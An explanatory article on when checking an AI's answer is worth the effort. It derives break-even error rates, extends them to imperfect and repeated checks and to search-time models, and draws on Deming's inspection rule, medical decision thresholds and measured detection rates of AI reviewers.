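# When Is It Worth Checking an AI's Answer? Cost-Benefit Models of Verification

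## The choice to check and the break-even rule

Verifying AI output means checking whether an answer is right before using it. For example, a programmer might run tests on code that an AI agent wrote, or a lawyer might look up the cases that a chatbot cited. Checking uses up some of the time the person hoped to save by using AI, so it is worthwhile only when the harm from the errors it is likely to catch would outweigh the effort. Statisticians and quality engineers worked out how to calculate this tradeoff decades ago for machine parts and bank transactions. Computer scientists who study how people work with AI have since adopted their methods.

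*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes two analysts who use the same AI model to draft a short brief on three companies, using numbers from their official filings. The job would take 90 minutes without AI. One analyst checks the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. Skipping the check saved 28 minutes, but whether it was worthwhile depends on the consequences of leaving the two figures wrong.

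### Three things to do with an answer

Someone who receives an AI's answer can use it unchecked, check it and repair it if it is wrong, or discard it and do the work by hand. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a formal model of work based on these options. In the basic version, a worker gains nothing by mixing delegation with manual work on one kind of task, because the payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks delegated. If delegating some of the tasks is good, delegating all of them is better. A very small difference in how well someone checks can therefore move them from doing everything by hand to delegating everything.

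The choice between using an answer and checking it depends on four quantities. The error rate, q, is the probability that the AI's answer is wrong for the type of task involved. The checking cost, k, is the time, effort or money that one full check takes. The loss, L, is the damage from using a wrong answer, such as having to reissue a report or spend a day tracing a bad figure to its source. The repair cost, R, is the time, effort or money needed to correct an error that a check has found. k, L and R can all be measured in minutes.

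Overreliance is accepting an AI answer that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) uses the terms this way, as does *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure such behaviour. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the pair to Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote in 1997 of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. Overreliance is a behaviour, whereas over-trust is the belief that the AI errs less often than it does.

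Whether overreliance or underreliance is more common seems to depend on the setting. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe overreliance as the most frequent error in experiments on AI-assisted decisions. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports the opposite. Teams missed 3.9% of their chances to take correct advice, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right.

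Rejecting a correct answer and accepting a wrong one rarely do equal harm, so counting how often each happens doesn't show which matters more. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) gives the example of a community health worker. If she rejects a correct answer, the chatbot has failed to help, but she can fall back on her training, supervisors and peers, whereas if she acts on a wrong answer, she may give a patient the wrong dose.

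### A check is bought information

A person who checks an answer gets information about whether it needs repair, but the answer improves only if someone then repairs it. That information has value only if it could change what the person does next. Checking a memo therefore has no value if the memo will be sent as it is no matter how many mistakes it contains, or if the person has already decided to redo it.

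This idea comes from statistical decision theory, where the "value of information" is the benefit a person can expect from learning an uncertain fact before choosing instead of after. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces the concept to Robert Schlaifer in 1959, Howard Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961, and Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*. In the simplest case, where the person cares only about average cost, the value of a piece of information is the expected cost of the best choice without it minus the expected cost of choosing with it. That difference is the most the person should pay for the information.

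### The break-even error rate

We assume a perfect check, one that finds every error and never rejects a correct answer. We also assume that the person would use the answer if they didn't check it.

Using the answer unchecked costs L with probability q and nothing otherwise, so the expected cost is qL. Checking first costs k every time. With probability q the check turns up an error, and repairing it costs R. No wrong answer gets through, so the expected cost is k + qR. The gain from checking is the difference:

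qL − (k + qR) = q(L − R) − k

The check is worth making when this is positive, that is, when

q(L − R) > k

The two options cost the same at the break-even error rate, k/(L − R). The value of the information from checking is q(L − R), and its cost is k. R is subtracted from L because a check that finds an error avoids the loss but adds the cost of repair. If repair costs as much as the loss, checking is not worthwhile at any error rate.

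Suppose a check takes 10 minutes, a wrong answer takes 600 minutes to undo if somebody uses it, and fixing it before then takes 10 minutes. Lijo uses the last two figures for illustration. With these numbers, the break-even error rate is 10/590, or 1.7%, about one wrong answer in 59.

| Error rate | Use unchecked (expected minutes) | Check first (expected minutes) | Gain from checking |
|---|---|---|---|
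| 1% | 6.0 | 10.1 | −4.1 |
| 1.7% | 10.2 | 10.2 | about 0 |
| 5% | 30.0 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| 20% | 120.0 | 12.0 | 108.0 |

A needless check wastes at most the ten minutes it takes. Wrongly skipping a check can do more harm, because the expected harm has no fixed limit and grows with the error rate and the size of the loss. Someone who can't tell which side of the break-even point they are on therefore has a reason to check.

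The last row of the table slightly overstates the check's value, because the person could do the job by hand instead of using an answer that is wrong one time in five. If the job takes 90 minutes by hand and the person makes no mistakes, doing it by hand is better than using the AI unchecked once the error rate passes 15% (90/600). At 20%, the check is therefore worth 78 minutes (90 − 12).

When repairing a bad draft takes a long time, doing the job by hand can be better than checking. If the only way to repair the draft is to redo all 90 minutes of the job, the break-even error rate rises slightly, to 10/510 or 2.0%. Above an error rate of 89%, a person does better to skip the AI's draft altogether than to check it, find it wrong and start over. A perfect check would be worth the most, 76.5 minutes, at an error rate of 15%, where using the answer unchecked and working by hand are equally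 good. It would be worth nothing at 0% or 100%, because a person who is certain that the answer is right or wrong already knows what to do.

Those limits are closer together when checking is slow. On GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, Lijo reports that an expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review an AI's version of it. If the expert has to start again after every failed draft, reviewing saves time only when fewer than about 72% of drafts fail. Experts preferred drafts by GPT-5, a 2025 model, to a human expert's work 39% of the time. If the other 61% count as failures, reviewing AI drafts is only 1.12 times as fast as working by hand. That count is harsh, because a draft can lose the comparison and still be usable.

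In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) model a choice in which a person can't check the AI's answer separately and must either accept it or solve the problem alone. Because solving takes effort, a rational person will accept whenever the AI's chance of being right is at least their own chance minus a discount, which equals the effort divided by what is at stake. If solving takes 90 minutes of work and 600 minutes are at stake, the discount is 15 percentage points, so even someone who never errs would accept answers that are wrong up to 15% of the time. Holstein and colleagues count it as overreliance when people defer to an AI although their own judgement would do better, and they argue that full information and perfect rationality do not prevent this.

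The break-even rule also affects how to interpret experiments, where researchers usually measure overreliance as the share of wrong answers that people accept. In the running example, a person who follows the rule checks nothing at an error rate of 1% and so accepts every wrong answer. Their measured overreliance is 100%, even though they chose the policy with the lowest expected cost. At an error rate of 5%, the same person checks everything and measured overreliance drops to zero. Researchers therefore need to compare the error rate, the cost of a check and the stakes before treating a high figure as evidence of laziness or bias.

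AI systems can also apply the rule, at least when somebody gives them the numbers. Lijo had an AI reviewer check drafted briefs in which a complete check took 27 minutes and an escaped error (a wrong answer that gets used because no check caught it) lost 600 minutes. The prompt gave no repair time, so the break-even error rate was 4.5%. When the stated error rate was 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 5%, where the options nearly tie, it checked every line in 54% of reviews, and from 10% upwards it did so in all of them. This is evidence that the rule is easy to apply, but it comes from one model with the times stated in its instructions and doesn't show that people apply the rule.

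### Deming's rule for factory parts

A factory that buys components faces the same choice. It can test each part on arrival, or put it straight into the product and pay for the failures. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming gives an answer of the same form in *Calidad, Productividad y Competitividad*, the Spanish edition of his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*. In one of his examples, testing a car engine before it joins the power train costs $20. Repairing an engine that fails the test costs $40, and repairing one that fails further down the line costs $1,000. In the notation used here, k is 20, R is 40 and L is 1,000, so the break-even is 20/960, or one bad engine in 48.

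Deming writes the rule with different letters. His k₁ is the cost of inspecting a part, and his k₂ is the extra cost of finding a defect late instead of at once. The factory pays for the replacement or first repair either way, so that cost cancels and k₂ equals L − R. He recommends inspecting every part when the fraction defective is above k₁/k₂ and none when it is below. He credits the name "break-even quality" to another statistician, Alexander Mood.

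Under these conditions, the cheapest plan is to inspect every part if each inspection saves money on average, and none if each one loses money. Inspecting a sample to decide what to do with the rest of the batch does not help when the supplier's process is stable, because defects then occur independently and the sample gives no information about the remaining parts.

Deming came across companies whose checking policies went against the break-even rule. A television manufacturer was testing all its incoming circuits at 30 cents each and finding one or two bad ones in 10,000. Replacing a bad circuit after assembly cost a hundred times as much as a test, so the break-even defect rate was 1%, more than sixty times the actual rate. The policy wasted 29.6 cents per circuit. With 60 circuits in a set, that came to nearly a tenth of the manufacturing cost. At a New York bank, reviewing a transaction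 cost 25 cents and correcting an error later cost $500. Errors occurred in about one in 1,000 transactions, twice the break-even rate, so checking was worthwhile even though errors were rare.

The break-even rule also applies to AI answers, but the loss from a missed error is much harder to estimate. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a summary for practitioners, assumes that the factory tests the finished product and that a bad part always makes the product fail. The factory therefore catches any missed defect before the product ships, at a known cost. Most AI-drafted memos go through no comparable test, so a mistake may surface months later in someone else's spreadsheet, or may never surface.

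### Finding the numbers

The checking cost is the easiest to measure, by timing a few dozen checks. The times should come from a clock, because people are poor judges of their own speed with AI. Lijo cites a 2025 study by the research group METR in which experienced software developers were off by about 40 percentage points when they estimated how AI had changed their speed.

Repair cost can also be measured by timing, provided the log records each repair separately. In Lijo's reanalysis of the same METR data, developers spent 14.9 minutes per task on fixes after review when they could use AI and 9.7 minutes when they could not, a difference that could be due to chance. These per-task averages depend on both how often a fix was needed and how long it took, so they are closer to qR than to R.

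The error rate takes more work to estimate. The usual method is to audit a batch of past answers against the truth and count the errors. Showing that the rate is below a low threshold takes many audits. By the rule of thumb Lijo uses, a person needs about three divided by the threshold, all without errors, to be 95% confident. For a threshold of 1.7%, that means about 176 correct answers in a row. The AI's stated confidence offers no obvious shortcut. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves that any method of judging whether a model's stated confidence is accurate can fail badly if it never compares answers with the truth, and that judging this gets harder as errors get rarer.

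The count also depends on what the auditor calls an error. *One note in three* (2026) examined three commercial AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical consultation and write the clinical note. The share of notes with a flagged error rose from 28% to 97% when only the standard of review changed. Anyone using the break-even rule has to define q and L for the same kinds of error, because an error rate that includes misplaced commas does not belong in the same formula as the loss from a wrong prescription.

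Huang and colleagues use ordinary records to estimate how long checking an AI's answer takes and how many errors it catches. One clinician read 38 chest X-ray cases both alone and with AI help, at least two weeks apart. A reading counted as correct only if it matched expert opinion on all 14 possible findings. The AI alone was right 36.8% of the time, the clinician alone 44.7% and the clinician with AI 39.5%. From these shares and the reading times, they infer that checking the AI took about 60% as long as reading the case unaided, and that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. The second estimate is fragile because the clinician with AI was right on only one more case than the AI alone (15 versus 14). Huang and colleagues also infer the stakes by assuming that the clinician was already checking the optimal amount, so their results can't show whether people check enough.

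People probably guess the loss less accurately than the other three quantities. No experiment seems to have compared the guesses, but writers who have tried to apply the rule agree that the loss is hard to estimate. Deming thought the business lost through a dissatisfied customer could be enormous and was impossible to estimate. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling in the Age of Low PPM Defectives*, accepts the formula as "logically unimpeachable" but observes that damage to a company's reputation dominates the cost of letting a defect through and is hard to quantify. A wrong guess also shifts the break-even error rate. In the running example, halving the loss to 300 minutes doubles the rate to 3.4%, and doubling the loss to 1,200 minutes lowers it to 0.8%.

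One way around this difficulty is to solve the formula for the loss. For a given error rate, checking is worthwhile when the loss from an error is greater than R + k/q. That threshold is 210 minutes at an error rate of 5% and 1,010 minutes at 1%. Most people could not say whether the loss from a wrong figure in a board paper is 400 minutes or 4,000, but they can say with some confidence that it is more than 210. Lijo takes the same approach when reporting how much time AI saves, giving the loss per error at which the tool stops being worthwhile and leaving readers to estimate their own loss.

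### What the rule takes for granted

The derivation assumed a perfect check, but real checkers miss errors and sometimes change answers that were already right. Deming warned that a person verifying transactions might find only half the errors, or two in three at best. A check that misses errors has less benefit for the same cost, which raises the break-even rate.

The break-even rule assumes a known error rate, but AI models and the tasks people give them change. Deming allowed buyers to skip inspection only if their records showed that quality was reliably better than break-even, and they still had to inspect some deliveries. When quality was close to break-even, he preferred to inspect everything, because it cost nearly the same as not inspecting and built up records faster. This advice goes beyond the formula, which treats each answer as a separate decision and leaves out the value of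 what a check teaches about later answers. The formula also treats a check as all or nothing, although a person can often skim an answer for two minutes instead of reading it for ten.

The break-even rule also assumes that only the average loss matters. Losing 600 minutes on one answer in a hundred counts the same as losing six minutes on every answer. A person or firm that could not survive the rare large loss should check even at error rates below the break-even.

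Finally, the person deciding whether to check is assumed to bear the whole loss. If the analyst who sent the unchecked brief would lose only 30 of the 600 minutes and the client the rest, the analyst's own break-even error rate would be 50% rather than 1.7%.

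## Allowing for checks that make mistakes

Two numbers describe how good a check is. The detection probability, d, is the chance that the check finds an error when there is one. The false-alarm probability, f, is the chance that it rejects a correct answer. The perfect check assumed so far has d = 1 and f = 0.

When a check misses an error, the person uses the wrong answer and loses L, just as if they had not checked. A false alarm wastes time because there is no error to repair. Suppose the person looks for one, can't find it and redoes the whole job. Let W be the cost of redoing the job correctly by hand.

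### Three options and two thresholds

The expected costs of the three options are:

- use the answer unchecked: qL
- check it and use it if it passes: k + q[dR + (1 − d)L] + (1 − q)fW
- redo the job without checking: W

Suppose again that a wrong answer costs 600 minutes and that a check and a repair take 10 minutes each. This time the job takes 60 minutes by hand, and the check finds 70% of errors and rejects 10% of correct answers. Checking then costs

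10 + q(0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 600) + (1 − q)(0.1 × 60) = 16 + 181q

| Error rate | Use unchecked (minutes) | Check first (minutes) | Redo (minutes) | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.0 | 17.8 | 60 | use |
| 3.8% | 22.8 | 22.9 | 60 | use or check |
| 10% | 60.0 | 34.1 | 60 | check |
| 24% | 144.0 | 59.4 | 60 | check or redo |
| 40% | 240.0 | 88.4 | 60 | redo |

There are now two break-even points. Using the answer unchecked costs the same as checking it when q = (k + fW) / (d(L − R) + fW), which is 16/419, or 3.8%. Checking costs the same as redoing the work when q = ((1 − f)W − k) / ((1 − d)L + dR − fW), which is 44/181, or 24%. Checking is the best of the three options only when q is between 3.8% and 24%.

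The lower threshold is the earlier break-even rate, adjusted for the check's mistakes. With a perfect check (d = 1 and f = 0), it reduces to k/(L − R), which was 1.7%. Someone who wrongly believes their check is perfect will therefore waste time checking answers with an error rate of, say, 3%.

The upper threshold exists in this example only because the check misses some errors. A perfect check followed by a repair never takes more than 20 minutes, while redoing the job by hand takes 60. But if 40% of answers are wrong and the check misses 30% of those, 12% of all answers will contain errors that get through. Those errors add an average of 72 minutes per answer, which is already longer than doing the job by hand.

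A fourth plan is to check the answer, repair any error that turns up, and redo the job if none does. With these numbers, this beats an immediate redo once the error rate passes 29%, because finding an error replaces a 60-minute redo with a 10-minute repair. The plan only works if the repaired answer has no other errors.

### When no error rate justifies the check

The band between the thresholds gets narrower as the check gets worse. In the table, only the quality of the check changes; the costs stay the same.

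| Errors found (d) | False alarms (f) | Check if the error rate is between | Largest gain (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.7% and 100% | 49.0 |
| 90% | 10% | 3.0% and 70% | 37.7 |
| 70% | 10% | 3.8% and 24% | 25.9 |
| 50% | 10% | 5.3% and 15% | 14.1 |
| 30% | 10% | 8.7% and 11% | 2.3 |
| 25% | 10% | never | none |
| 70% | 30% | 6.5% and 19% | 15.1 |
| 70% | 50% | 9.0% and 13% | 4.3 |
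| 70% | 60% | never | none |

Like a perfect check, an imperfect one is most useful at the error rate where using the answer and redoing the job take the same time on average, here 10%. This is because more errors make checking more attractive compared with using the answer, which is the better alternative below 10%, but less attractive compared with redoing the job, which is better above it. At 10%, a check that catches a share d of errors and wrongly flags a share f of correct answers saves an average of 0.1 × d × 590 minutes by catching errors, wastes 0.9 × f × 60 on false alarms, and takes 10 to do, so the gain is 59d − 54f − 10 minutes. If that is negative, checking isn't worthwhile at any error rate. For example, a check that wrongly flags 10% of correct answers has to catch at least 26% of errors to be worthwhile.

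Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, get a similar result for medical tests. In their model a positive result always leads to the same treatment, and the largest benefit of a test, before subtracting its cost, is proportional to d − f, which statisticians call the Youden index. A checker who rejects 30% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones has an index of zero and provides no information, so the check has no value even if it is free.

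Some AI checkers come close to that. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested small language models that checked answers and sent any they judged wrong for repair. The index ranged from 0.03 to 0.46 across seven settings.

They also found that false alarms can do more damage than in the running example, because an AI that tries to repair a correct answer can make it wrong. On a set of school maths problems, they deliberately gave the repairing model an unsuitable prompt. Of the original answers, 70.0% were correct. That share fell to 69.0% when the model repaired each answer until most of the checker's votes were favourable, and to 11.6% when it did five rounds of repair regardless of the votes.

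If a repair fixes a wrong answer with probability α and breaks a right one with probability β, it helps on average only when the chance that the answer is already right is below α/(α + β). In Wu and colleagues' measurements, that limit was 95% in a favourable setting and 29% in a bad one. Repairing an answer with a 50% chance of being right would therefore help on average only in the favourable setting.

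All these calculations treat d as fixed, although people tend to find a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

### The medical version

Doctors face this problem too. A doctor who suspects a disease can withhold treatment, order a test or treat straight away, and both the test and the treatment can do harm. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the "testing threshold", the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment threshold", the doctor should treat without testing. In between, the doctor should test and let the result decide. For AI answers, an error corresponds to the disease, and redoing the work corresponds to the treatment.

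The thresholds can be very low when a missed case is dangerous. *Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching* applied the method to emergency patients who might have acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks, and put the testing threshold at 2.0%.

Böttcher and Felder credit part of this idea to Peirce, who in 1884 valued tornado forecasts by the profit from correct predictions minus the loss from false ones. His formula has no upper threshold because he left out the case where a tornado is so likely that people would take precautions without a forecast.

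### Agents that check a stored fact before acting

An AI agent that keeps notes between sessions has to decide whether to trust them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, give the example of a shipping address that an agent stored sixty days ago. The agent can send routine documents there without checking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable. If it can't confirm the address, it should decline to ship. Declining loses the same amount whether or not the address is right, so it plays the same role as redoing the work.

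Pauker and Kassirer varied the probability of disease, whereas Wang and colleagues hold constant the probability that the fact is wrong and vary the damage from acting on it. As the damage grows, the best choice can change from acting to verifying, and then to declining without verifying.

Suppose the stored fact has a 10% chance of being wrong, a check takes 10 minutes and gives the right verdict 90% of the time, and declining loses 60 minutes. By their formulas, verifying is best when acting on a wrong fact would lose between 231 and 3,920 minutes. Above that range, the agent should decline without checking, because even a fact that passes has a 1.2% chance of being wrong, which is too risky when the loss is so large. Higher stakes therefore call for more checking only up to a point, unless a better check is available.

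Even a perfect check can take too long to be worthwhile. If the fact is wrong, the agent declines after checking, which it could have done without the check. Checking can save the time lost by declining only when the fact is right. Verifying is therefore never the best choice, whatever the stakes, if it takes at least (1 − q) times the time lost by declining. In the example that limit is 54 minutes, but for a fact that is 90% likely to be wrong it is only six. The earlier 89% limit, for drafts that have to be redone from scratch, follows from the same rule.

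Wang and colleagues built a program that applies these ideas and tested it in simulated tasks. When they changed only the size of the loss, the program verified in 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases. In their main test, a policy of running every usable check still took harmful actions in 23.7% of cases, because it had no rule for declining when the results left too much risk. Their program took no harmful actions and carried out every safe one. It did less well in a second simulated environment, where it took harmful actions in 7.9% of cases and failed to carry out 29% of the safe actions.

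### Adding a second check

If a check misses too many errors, one remedy is to add a second check. The break-even rule still applies, but the error rate to use is the rate among answers that passed the first check.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, give a formula for checks that err independently, meaning that passing one check doesn't change a wrong answer's chance of passing the next, or a right answer's. Each check an answer passes multiplies the odds that it is wrong by (1 − d)/(1 − f), which in the running example is 0.3/0.9, or one third. An answer that starts with odds of 1 to 9 of being wrong has odds of 1 to 27 after passing one check and 1 to 81 after passing two, so the error rate falls from 10% to 3.6% to 1.2%.

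A second check of the same quality isn't worth making in that case, because 3.6% is just below the lower threshold of 3.8%. If 20% of answers are wrong to begin with, 7.7% of those that pass are wrong, and a second check saves an average of about 13 minutes per answer.

This assumes that the person acts if either check rejects the answer. The pair then finds 91% of errors and rejects 19% of correct answers. If the person acts only when both checks reject the answer, the pair rejects 1% of correct answers but finds only 49% of errors. Böttcher and Felder show that the order of two independent tests doesn't affect their combined accuracy, only the cost. If one rejection is enough, it makes sense to start with a check that is cheap or rejects many answers, because the second check can be skipped whenever the first rejects.

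They warn that real test results may be correlated. If two checkers miss exactly the same errors, the second adds only time or money spent and perhaps more false alarms. The value of a second check therefore depends on the share of the first checker's misses that it catches. With a starting error rate of 20%, a second ten-minute check has to catch at least 34% of those misses to be worthwhile. Even an AI check that costs almost nothing would need to catch 12% to make up for its false alarms.

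### How much AI reviewers miss

Measured detection rates for AI reviewers vary widely. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a test of AI code review, the best systems caught about a third of known defects. Most of them could not run code or use tools. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), an agent using Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% of bugs within its top five findings, compared with 47.7% for the older Opus 4.6. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) reports detection rates of 78.1% for Grok 4.6 and 74.7% for GLM 5.3 on 265 code changes that each introduced a security flaw.

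The share of errors a checker finds depends on its instructions as well as on the model. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, put 357 errors into 30 scientific papers and tested twelve reviewing systems. When given a one-sentence request to referee the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, found 28.8% with the same request and 61.0% with detailed instructions. With the detailed instructions, it found 91% of the numerical errors but only 27% of the false statements about cited papers. A single value of d can therefore be badly wrong for the kind of error that matters most.

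The false-alarm rate, f, is harder to estimate from these studies. It is the share of correct answers that a reviewer rejects, but researchers usually report the share of the reviewer's comments that are wrong. On machine-learning papers without planted errors, Zubeldia and colleagues judged 13% of GPT-5.5's comments false when it had detailed instructions. There were nine false comments on 15 papers, so up to 60% of the papers could have received one. A reviewer whose comments are mostly useful can also miss most defects. In *CR-Bench-v2*, 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but it detected only 8.1% of the known defects.

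### Errors that checkers share

The cheapest second check is to ask the AI to review its own work, and this does find errors. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave models 89 pieces of their own code with proven security flaws, and the models recognised 70 of them as vulnerable.

Still, a model is not an ideal checker of its own answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models lean towards accepting wrong answers from themselves or their own model family. Models that tend to give more similar answers also accept more of each other's errors. Some of this apparent favouritism may arise because certain errors are hard to see. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at spotting errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's.

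A model from another company may still make the same mistakes as the model it checks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models often gave the same wrong answer, and the errors of more accurate models overlapped more. Comparing two models' answers can't reveal these shared errors, and taking a vote may not help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model chose the right answer on 98.4% of questions.

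*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides the numbers needed to value a second review. The test used 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, according to the logs. A fresh session of the same model found 56 of them and missed 94. GPT-5.4 found 64 of the 150 (43%), but only 29 of the 94 that the first review had missed (31%). Together the two reviews found 85 errors, whereas independent reviewers with the same detection rates would have found about 96. A second review by the original model found only eight of those 94 missed errors (9%).

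By the running example's standard, the GPT-5.4 review would be worth adding if it were nearly free, but the repeat review would not. The advantage may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, since two GPT-5.4 reviews did about as well as the mixed pair. Song also used a program to match comments to errors and did not check its accuracy by hand.

An AI reviewer may add more to a human one. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, the Opus 5 agent found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the code went into the main version, and 64.2% of those that reviewers had missed and that were found only later. The second figure is lower, so the AI and human reviewers miss some of the same bugs, but it is still far above the 34% needed to justify even a ten-minute check. The true figure for missed bugs could be lower than 64.2%, because nobody can count bugs that neither people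 nor later use of the software has revealed.

Checkers that work in different ways seem to overlap least in the errors they catch. Zubeldia and colleagues compared Claude Code, which wrote small programs to test the numbers in the astrophysics papers, with their own system, Skepthical, which also had to open and read the cited papers. For numerical and citation errors, whether one system caught an error was almost unrelated to whether the other did. Their detection rates imply that using both would miss only about 2% of the numerical errors but around 40% of the citation errors, because neither system was good at finding those.

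## Deciding how much effort to put into a check

In the models so far, a check takes a fixed amount of effort and has a fixed chance of finding an error, but a longer check is usually more likely to find one. Lijo models the choice of how long to check as a search for something that may not be there, a problem navies had to solve during the Second World War.

### Checking as a search

*Search Theory* (Richardson, 1986) traces the subject to a US Navy research group that studied how to find submarines. Much of the mathematics was still in a confidential report when Koopman (1957) published a reworked version in *The Theory of Search*. Searchers later used the theory to look for a hydrogen bomb lost off Spain and for the sunken submarine *Scorpion*.

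The basic formula describes a random search. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) derives it from the case of a searcher who wanders over an area and sees everything within a narrow strip along the path. Each short piece of the path has the same small, independent chance of passing the target. The chance of missing the target on the whole path is the product of the chances of missing it on each piece, so it shrinks exponentially as the path gets longer. When the strip's total area equals the area being searched, the searcher has only a 63% chance of having found the target, because some places have been covered more than once and others not at all. Twice as much searching raises the chance to 86%.

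Lijo applies this to a person checking a draft. If the draft contains an error, the chance of having found it after V minutes is

1 − exp(−V/T)

where T is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If T is 5 minutes, the person finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 98% in twenty. Every extra five minutes catches 63% of the errors that are left, so the benefit of looking longer keeps falling. Huang and colleagues use the same curve in their model of delegation. They show that dividing the effort equally among several rounds of checking doesn't change the total chance of finding an error.

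### The best time to stop

Lijo's model makes several simplifying assumptions. A draft contains at most one error that matters, repairs always work, and the person never mistakes a correct answer for a wrong one. They also decide in advance how long to check and read for that long even if they find an error early. The expected cost of checking for V minutes is then

V + q[(1 − exp(−V/T))R + exp(−V/T)L]

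To find the best V, consider what one more minute is worth. It finds an error with a probability of about (q/T)exp(−V/T), and finding one saves L − R. The person should therefore continue as long as

(q/T) exp(−V/T) (L − R) > 1

The first minute is the most productive. If it isn't worthwhile, no check is, and that is the case when q is below T/(L − R). This threshold has the same form as the break-even error rate, with the average search time in place of the cost of a full check. Above the threshold, the best checking time is

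V = T × ln(q ÷ [T/(L − R)])

In Lijo's example, T is 5 minutes, R is 10 and L is 600, so the threshold is 5/590, or 0.85%. The table gives the best checking time at several error rates.

| Error rate | Best checking time (minutes) | Errors found | Answers with an escaped error | Expected total cost (minutes) | Expected cost unchecked (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 0.50% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
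| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 0.85% | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 0.85% | 9.5 | 12.0 |
| 5% | 8.9 | 83% | 0.85% | 14.4 | 30.0 |
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 0.85% | 18.3 | 60.0 |
| 30% | 17.8 | 97% | 0.85% | 25.8 | 180.0 |

Being able to stop a check early matters most when errors are fairly rare. At an error rate of 2%, the expected loss is 12.0 minutes with no check, 11.8 with a ten-minute check, and 9.5 with a check of just over four minutes.

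Checking time falls with the logarithm of the error rate. A tenfold drop, from 10% to 1%, removes 11.5 minutes of checking. If a wrong answer led to a loss of 6,000 minutes instead of 600, checking would be worthwhile down to an error rate of about 0.08%, and a further drop from 1% to 0.1% would remove another 11.5 minutes. Going from 90% to 99% accuracy would then save this checker as much time as going from 99% to 99.9%, although the first looks like a much bigger advance on a leaderboard.

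### Better AI, same escaped errors

Once the AI's error rate is above the threshold, a well-informed checker misses errors in 0.85% of answers, whether the AI is wrong 1% of the time or 30% (fourth column of the table). This is because the checker searches until the chance that the draft had an error and they missed it has fallen to T/(L − R). That value doesn't depend on how often the AI is wrong, so a worse AI only makes the search longer.

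As the AI improves, the work gets faster, but the finished product doesn't become more accurate until the AI's error rate drops below 0.85%. Below that rate, the person stops checking, and every error the AI makes stays in the finished product. Confirming that the error rate is that low would require auditing about 350 drafts and finding no errors.

Making errors easier to find reduces the number that escape. Suppose the AI links every figure to its source, and the average search time halves to 2.5 minutes. The share of answers with an escaped error also halves, to 0.42%. At an error rate of 10%, checking time falls from 12.3 minutes to 7.9. At 1.5%, it rises slightly, from 2.9 minutes to 3.2, because the person now looks for errors that previously weren't worth the time to find. The total expected cost still falls. Lijo has not tested this prediction.

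### What over-trust costs

The table assumes that the checker knows the AI's error rate. Suppose the AI is wrong 10% of the time, but the person believes it is wrong only 1% of the time. They check for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3 and miss errors in 8.5% of answers instead of 0.85%. This saves about 12 minutes per answer on checking and repairs, but the extra missed errors add losses of almost 46 minutes, leaving the person 33.5 minutes worse off per answer.

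Lijo gives a general formula for this loss. If someone believes the error rate is m times lower than it is, and both they and a well-informed person would do at least some checking, over-trust costs an average of

T × (m − 1 − ln m)

The term T × ln m is the checking time saved, and T × (m − 1) is the extra harm from escaped errors, after subtracting the repairs avoided. L does not appear in the formula because higher stakes make each escaped error more harmful but also make the over-trusting person check for longer, and the two effects cancel out.

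The loss is smaller if over-trust leads someone to skip the check completely. A person who believes the error rate is 0.5% when it is actually 5% doesn't check and loses 15.6 minutes.

Under-trust wastes less time than over-trust. In this example, believing that the AI errs ten times more often than it does wastes 7 minutes, about a fifth of the time wasted by the opposite mistake. Being wrong by a factor of two hardly matters in either direction, wasting 1.5 minutes for over-trust and 1.0 for under-trust. A rough estimate of the error rate is therefore good enough for deciding how long to check, provided it isn't several times too low.

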